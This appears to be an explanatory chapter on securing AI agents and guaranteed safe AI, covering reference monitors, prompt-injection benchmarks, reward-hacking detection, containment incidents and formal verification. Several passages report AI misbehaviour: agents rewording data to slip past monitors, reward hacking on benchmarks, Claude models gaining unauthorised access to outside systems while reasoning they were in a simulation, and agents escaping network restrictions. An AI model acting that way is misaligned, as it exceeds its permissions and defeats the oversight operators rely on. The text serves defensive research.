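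Many operations are hard to judge on their own. For example, a guide on the web may tell an agent to install a small script. This is normal when setting up a software project, but it could also be the first step of an attack. Kairos can therefore defer a decision as well as release or refuse an operation. If $\sigma$ is the record of everything that has crossed the boundary so far, the policy's decision about a new operation $e$ is

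$$\delta(\sigma, e) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if a rule forbids } e, \\ \text{release} & \text{if } e \text{ passes two checks}, \\ \text{defer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first check is whether the values that direct the operation, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source. The second is whether the destination may receive data as sensitive as the data being sent. Kairos releases a request that sends public data to an address from the user's instructions, but defers the same request if the address comes from an email.

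While a file change is on hold, the agent can continue working on a temporary copy. If the new script then tries to send out a private key, the monitor can block the transfer and discard the script. When the agent needs an immediate answer to a request, such as loading a web page, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. A person or a second language model, which Hempel and colleagues call the *oracle*, makes the decisions that the policy defers.

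Kairos guarantees that every operation with an outside effect goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused operation never has a visible effect outside. These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, even if it hacks its reward. They depend on the monitored channels being the only ways out and on the host computer, the virtual machine and the monitor all working correctly. They also depend on the company running the model not helping the attacker, because Kairos lets traffic between the agent and that company through.

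Only testing can show whether the monitor releases the right operations, because the guarantees do not cover this. Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with five other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 *prompt injection* attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Of the five, the table includes the two that restrict the agent's actions, Progent and CaMeL. In Progent, a language model derives rules for tool use from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program before the agent sees any untrusted material. The agent was GPT-4.1 in every case.

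| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything it would have deferred, about as many attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of the attack-free tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, while the oracle let the agent complete more tasks. On another benchmark, where an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. That attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, and one who knew the policy and the oracle might do better.

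These tests did not use the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers wrote an adapter that passed each simulated tool call to the monitor. The calls named the tool and its arguments, which a monitor at a real boundary would have to infer from file operations and network requests. The tests are therefore better evidence for the decision procedure than for the complete system. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

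### What an exact record leaves open

A filter that stops a vehicle before a wall needs a safety margin because its distance sensor may be wrong, but a reference monitor needs no margin to read a command because it receives the command itself. If a rule forbids changes to a certain folder, the monitor can determine exactly whether a request names that folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can tighten such rules safely as long as enforcement works, because removing actions from the permitted list never allows something that the old list prohibited.

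But the monitor may not be able to predict what a command will cause. For example, it can detect that an agent is writing a program to a file, but not what the program will do when someone runs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this difficulty the *semantic gap*. People state their wishes in terms such as "do not share sensitive data", while the monitor has to enforce rules about files, addresses and programs. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to prove that formal rules capture what a person meant. In one case the paper examines, a coding agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had exempted another command that could do the same.

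The labels on data may also be wrong. Kairos marks data as trusted or sensitive according to where it came from, but it cannot follow the data through the model. Instead, it compares outgoing text with the text that went in, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. If the agent rewords or encodes sensitive data, the monitor may not recognise it. Hempel and colleagues therefore evaluate the monitor's decisions on the assumption that the agent does not deliberately disguise data. This is reasonable for an agent misled by an outsider, but less so for one trained for reward with the monitor in place. If refusals reduce its reward, training could favour forms of data that the monitor does not recognise.

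A more cautious monitor could treat everything the agent writes as untrusted once the agent has read anything untrusted, but according to Hempel and colleagues, it would then defer almost every later operation. Even a correct label shows only where data came from, so a signed document from a known company can still contain false statements or harmful instructions.

The record is exact only if the agent cannot write to it. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested loaded a forged entry in a saved session as if the user had written it. In such a system, a check may rely on a history that the agent wrote itself.

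### Language models as monitors

Developers can ask a second language model to judge requests that no fixed rule covers. This model can use some of the context that fixed rules miss, but its verdict is again an estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that such a monitor has no precise specification to verify it against, and that hostile text can mislead it. An agent trained or selected for reward may also find the monitor's systematic errors, as happens with other learned checks.

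Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose keeping the monitor's uncertainty instead of turning each estimate into a yes or a no. In their example, an agent tries to send an outside service a request based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message refers to a confidential matter and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that judges each message separately and blocks only above 0.5 would let the request through. But if whether one message is confidential is independent of whether the other is, the chance that at least one is confidential is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$, or about 0.59. Without assuming independence, it could be as high as 0.70. Their method uses this kind of upper bound, so it blocks the request. It may also block harmless requests, since the true probability could be as low as 0.45.

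Such a calculation needs error rates for the classifiers and other tools. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate these rates from labelled examples and allow for the limited number of tests, as Scarbro and Mangal's shield does for image errors. The method assumes that an attacker cannot change the rates. An agent that searches for inputs the classifier misjudges would violate this assumption.

Kairos instead limits how much damage a mistaken oracle can do. The oracle can release only operations that the policy has deferred, not those it has refused. If the oracle gives no answer, or one the software cannot read, the operation does not go ahead. Injections can still mislead the oracle. In the test with rewritten injections, most of the attacks that still succeeded were on tasks where the user had asked the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the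 user's own.

### Finding out whether a score was earned

A record of commands could also show whether an agent earned its score honestly. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system that follows a benchmark run from task setup to final score. It records what the agent could read and change, what the agent submitted for grading, and where the score came from. Before any agent starts, a separate analysis checks the task files for possible ways to cheat.

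To study how agents cheat, the researchers assembled 456 runs, of which 314, or 69 percent, contained reward hacking. This percentage does not measure how often agents cheat, although the researchers present it as confirmation of the scale of the problem. They started with more than 31,000 public runs and kept those with complete records and a fixed version of the task, so the sample was not random. Some of the cheating was elicited. Two of the three collections held 31,482 runs but supplied only 73 of the 456, including 62 with reward hacking. If those 62 were the only cases in the two collections, the rate there would be 0.2 percent. The true rate could be much higher, because nobody classified the other runs in the same way.

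The corpus is more useful for showing how cheating happens. Half of the first attempts came at least 60 percent of the way through a run, often after legitimate work. Checking only the initial setup or the final answer would miss many of them. Ordinary benchmark records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score. For example, a transcript may show that an agent tried to change a file, but not whether the grading program used it.

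Zheng and colleagues tested how much the extra records help. They created 144 runs from 60 tasks; some runs were honest and others repeated known exploits. BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 96 percent of those, or 84 percent of all 144. It did not label any of the exploits as clean, but it wrongly flagged the agent in three honest runs.

A language model that received only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. This result comes from a separate sample of 40 runs, so the gap between 36 and 96 percent does not precisely measure how much the extra records help. Accuracy this low also suggests that the sample contained unusually misleading transcripts, or that chance played a part. Still, a developer could not rely on this detector, because it missed 65 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5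 percent of the honest runs.

Better records of agents' actions cannot settle every case. In one task, agents had to match billing records belonging to the same customer. One agent inferred the matches from the billing records, while another copied published answers. Both received full marks from a grading program that worked as intended and that neither had altered. A record of an agent's actions can show that it downloaded a file, but someone still has to judge whether the task allowed the file's use. BenchShield asks language models to make this judgement, but they cannot change the recorded events.

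Zheng and colleagues also examined which exploits six ordinary isolation measures would have prevented. For four of their seven categories of weakness, including access to hidden answers and control over the source of the score, running the grading program in a separate environment would have blocked the known exploits in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks. None of the six measures helped with grading programs that counted a crash as a success, or with tests that did not capture the purpose of the task.

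### A boundary that nobody had measured

A monitor can check every request on the channels it covers and still fail if there is another channel. Whether such a channel exists is a physical fact about the computers and cables involved, so people have to measure it.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show the risk of assuming that a test environment is isolated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment that included a fourth incident. The models' task was to find hidden information in a fictional scenario. Their instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred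 if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A simple automatic test of whether the environment could reach an outside address, made before each run and every hour during it, would probably have revealed the connection long before the run ended.

Finding the incidents afterwards also depended on knowing which tests had internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have had access. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then ran an initial scan of about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

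The models were poor at judging whether their environment was real or simulated. One spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, although it later recognised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards explanations that let it continue. An agent is therefore unreliable at judging whether a boundary is real when it can complete its task only if the boundary is not.

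A model's mistake can also spread to a monitor. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the records of the first three incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Because the tests used known incidents, they may overstate how well the monitors would detect new ones.

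Isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these cases with one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. A test of the boundary would have correctly shown that the model had access. Preventing the actions would have required rules about how the model could use that access, or a better-behaved model.

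A boundary can also be incomplete. In another 2026 incident, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this partly to checks that missed some indirect routes out. The paper rejects the conclusion that containment cannot work against capable models, but acknowledges that it is hard to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

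### Testing the boundary continually

OpenAI has since begun using its own models to look for such gaps. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company moved training and testing offline and had its strongest models attack the containment. The models found weaknesses in the virtual machines and in the separation from the internet and between tasks. The guarantees of a system like Kairos depend on these protections holding.

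In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company's strongest models now test the containment continually. Passing one test would not be enough, because any later change to the software or network can open a new route out, and a more capable model may find a route that earlier ones missed. A test can also miss existing routes, especially if the model attacking the boundary is weaker than the one the boundary is meant to contain, or does not try as hard as it could.

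According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI also monitors models during training and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit how long a breach can last but cannot recall data that has already left, so actions that cannot be undone have to be checked before the command runs.

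## Dividing trust between the rule, the sensors and the enforcement

A company claims that its warehouse robot will not injure anyone during a shift. The robot must stop when a person comes too close, and the engineers have proved that this rule prevents collisions in a mathematical model of the warehouse. Whether the claim is true of the real warehouse depends on four premises:

- The rule describes real safety, so nobody gets hurt as long as the robot obeys it.
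- The measurements are within their stated error.
- The model of the world is right, for example about how fast people walk and how quickly the robot brakes.
- Nothing can bypass the enforcement.

If all four premises hold and the proof is correct, nobody gets hurt. An injury therefore means that at least one premise was false or the proof contains a mistake.

### Adding up the risks

The chance of an injury during a shift is at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails:

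$$P(\text{injury}) \le p_{\text{rule}} + p_{\text{measurement}} + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{enforcement}}.$$

The bound holds even if the premises do not fail independently. If two fail in the same shift, the sum counts that shift twice, which only makes the bound more conservative.

This example uses invented values of 0.0001 for the rule, 0.01 for measurement, 0.001 for the model and 0.0001 for enforcement. They add up to 0.0112, or about one shift in 90. The table shows what happens if the engineers make one part ten times more reliable.

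| Improved part | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0112 | – |
| Rule | 0.01111 | 0.8% |
| Enforcement | 0.01111 | 0.8% |
| Model | 0.0103 | 8% |
| Measurement | 0.0022 | 80% |

With these numbers, more work on the rule would achieve little until the sensors improve. Dependence between the failures hardly matters. If they are independent, the chance that at least one premise fails is 0.01119, and if the other three premises fail only in shifts when measurement also fails, it is 0.01. The chance of an injury may be lower still, because some failures are harmless. For example, a sensor that reports a worker as closer than they are breaks the measurement premise but only makes the robot stop.

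Redundancy can reduce the largest term. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in $n$ cases, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. If the robot has two independent detectors and stops when either one detects a person, the measurement term falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the total falls to 0.0013.

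This also changes which components are *trusted parts*, meaning those whose failure alone can make the guarantee false. A single camera is a trusted part. If there are two detectors, neither is a trusted part, but a power supply they share still is. For a language-model agent behind a reference monitor, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count the model as trusted, but it does count the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor, the policy and any data labels the policy uses.

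We can leave the model out because a claim about enforcement alone can be very strong. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) prove that no output of the model can cause a forbidden action if a correctly built gate checks every action by fixed rules. They distinguish this from overall safety, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email and the gate will let it through. Their theorem covers enforcement, but not whether the rule forbids the right actions.

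### Where the numbers come from

Measurement is the easiest premise to quantify, because engineers can compare a sensor with a more accurate instrument. But showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one shift in 10,000, they need about 30,000 shifts without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still get through a given million without a failure 37 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

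Engineers can check the model by counting how often recorded events fall outside its predictions. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most 0.00001 at each step, the probability that it is wrong at least once in a 100-step task is at most about 0.001.

The rule and the enforcement are harder to assess than the sensors. Accident records show how often people were hurt even though a machine obeyed its rule, but a new kind of machine has no such records. Tests of enforcement find only the weaknesses that the testers think of. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

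The numbers for these two premises are therefore mostly judgements, and the advice to improve the sensors first depends on them. If the chance that the rule is inadequate could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.05, the total could range from 0.0112 to 0.0611, and the rule might be the bigger problem. This probably applies to a monitor that checks file access, since its rules may not capture what the user wanted.

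Even a well-measured error rate may not hold once conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would invalidate the earlier test miles. An agent trained for reward can cause a much larger shift. The taxiing aircraft, for example, might learn to spend more time where its network performs badly. If the warehouse robot's camera fails in 1 percent of positions, and training raises the share of time the robot spends in them from 1 to 30 percent, the measurement term rises from 0.01 to 0.3. A system that could recognise a test might also behave differently during it, and its test record would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

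The sum is still a valid bound after such a change only if it uses the current agent's failure rates. Engineers therefore have to measure those rates again after training or use error limits that hold in every state.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that would make such premises explicit for advanced AI systems. Each approach has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally a proof that anyone can check.

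For an autonomous vehicle, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would include the road, the weather, the other parts of the vehicle and the behaviour of other road users. If the vehicle left the conditions the model covers, a backup system would take over. The backup would have to meet fewer safety requirements, but under weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

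The specification corresponds to the rule in the four premises, and the world model can include the sensors and their errors. The verifier is meant to rule out mistakes in the proof, a possibility the sum above ignores. It may be the easiest part to trust, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, even one that was very hard to find. People therefore need not trust the AI system that found it.

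Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary safety tests are at levels 1 and 2. Level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be above zero. This guarantee, like that of a safety filter, does not depend on how developers trained the system.

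They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A system that has done so has no reason to push further, whereas one with an unbounded reward can always gain more. This helps only if the specification is right. An agent can exploit a proxy for harm just as it can exploit a proxy for reward, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate when it constrains a strong optimiser.

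### Proofs about a model and the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40. The same limit applies in the warehouse, where a better rule does not remove the sensor errors.

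Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models needed to guard against the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, a model might have to simulate years of activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in a single minimal cell. Someone would also have to measure the body in enough detail to start the simulation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that the necessary biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

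The main reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can specify that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving its exact value or requiring precise starting data. A proof that covers every behavior the model allows also covers the real system, as long as the system's behavior stays within that range. The water-tank shield in an earlier section worked this way, using a range of possible flows instead of a prediction. The paper also argues that the choice is not just between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that the chance of some event is at most 1 percent.

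The disagreement is then about whether a model can allow enough possibilities to be true and still rule out enough to be useful. This seems achievable for a car's brakes. A model in which a new virus might do anything to the body would certainly be true, but no use of the virus would pass a safety check based on it.

A reader of Dickson's post replied that the virus example misrepresents the proposal. One suggestion in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires no simulation of the body. The correction is fair, but the difficulty is then in the rule instead of the model, because the machine could obey a list of forbidden sequences perfectly and still produce a dangerous one that nobody had listed.

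The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA has changed the programme's focus twice. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected, so ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for verification. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although the first-round projects will run to completion. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed rolling funding for the cybersecurity work.

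*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, by its current director, Nora Ammann, says the programme will end in late 2027 and hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. Ammann also thinks an international agreement to let powerful AI act only through a verified gatekeeper is less likely than before.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI, not the difficulty of modelling the world, so they do not settle the argument with Dickson. They do postpone its most direct test, because the gap between model and reality is smallest in software, where a proof can cover the program that will actually run. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. Dickson accepts that verifying code is worthwhile. Hatfield-Dodds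 broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to check these most carefully.

### Checking the model during operation

A system can test some of its assumptions while it runs. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that automatically derives these checks from a model already proved safe. A *model monitor* tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. A *controller monitor* tests whether the model allows the controller's latest decision. A *prediction monitor* tests whether that decision would remain safe if the world departed from the model by up to a stated amount. When a check fails, the system switches to a fallback.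 The monitor that Hunt and colleagues left out of their camera-based filter was this kind of check on the environment.

A car's model might predict that full braking slows it by between 5 and 6 metres per second every second. If the car brakes fully from 20 metres per second, its speed after a tenth of a second should be between 19.4 and 19.5. A reading of 19.8 means that either the model is wrong, perhaps because the road is icy, or the speed sensor is. The monitor cannot determine which, but either would be a reason to stop relying on the proof.

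The alarm may come too late. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop, but at the 2 that the ice allows, it needs 100. If it started braking 45 metres from an obstacle, the monitor would detect the ice, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. A prediction monitor could have prevented this by making the car slow down earlier, but only if its designers had allowed for braking that weak.

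Measurement error delays the alarm further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.2 metres per second, the monitor must allow an extra 0.4 in the difference between two readings. The ice might then go unnoticed for up to 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels almost 6 metres. A stricter monitor would react sooner but also raise false alarms on dry roads.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one stands by as a fallback. The verifier only has to show that, over at least the next two steps, the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. This is a much smaller proof than showing that the advanced controller is safe forever. However, the cautious controller must now be trusted, and the design fails if both controllers depend on the same faulty sensor.

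A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers such monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is true of an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee depends on a model, a monitor can detect some of the cases in which the guarantee no longer applies. A monitor cannot test the rule, however. It also relies on measurements, so an agent that can stage readings to fit the model's predictions will pass.

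### Proving that a check ran

Dickson also notes that someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. A user of an online service has even less evidence. *Attestation* partly solves this problem for software. It is a signed statement from a computer's hardware, or from the cloud company that runs it, about which program the computer ran.

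In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents that developers offer online. A developer may falsely claim to use a *guardrail*, a program that checks the agent's responses or use of tools. In their system, the developer runs a public guardrail program in an isolated part of a server and then loads the private agent into it. When the program starts, the server computes a fingerprint of the program's code. For each response, the server signs a document containing this fingerprint and a fingerprint of the user's request and the response.

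The user computes both fingerprints independently and compares them with the document. If they match and the signature is valid, the response came from that guardrail program. The developer does not have to reveal how the agent works.

In tests, the researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification detected every change. Response times rose by 25 to 38 percent. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the isolated part needs a lot of memory.

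The proof supports only the enforcement premise, and only under certain conditions. Users must trust Amazon, whose servers the researchers used, to compute the fingerprints correctly and keep the signing keys safe. The public program must also have no flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the isolated part and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions and contain no executable code.

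An unsafe response that the guardrail misses gets the same valid proof as a safe one, and both guardrails in the experiments made many errors. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. The other guardrail, a fact checker, missed 19 percent of the false claims and rejected 39 percent of the true ones.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can make this worse by privately searching for harmful responses that the guardrail accepts. The signed document covers only one request and one response, so it would not show that the developer had generated a thousand responses and published the most profitable one that passed. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, and recommend that users demand guardrails the research community has tested thoroughly.

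Attestation also does not show that the check's inputs were true. In these experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The signed program could show that it had contacted the genuine service, but users had to decide whether to trust the answer. The fact checker relied on web searches, so its result could carry a valid signature and still rest on a false web page. Similarly, if a robot's sensor overestimates the distance to a worker, attestation would correctly confirm that the distance rule ran and that the robot passed.

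Better-protected sensors could close part of this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it. A camera built this way could sign its images, and a check could reject any image without a valid signature. That would stop an agent from replacing images on their way to the check, but the camera would still sign an image of a picture held in front of its lens.
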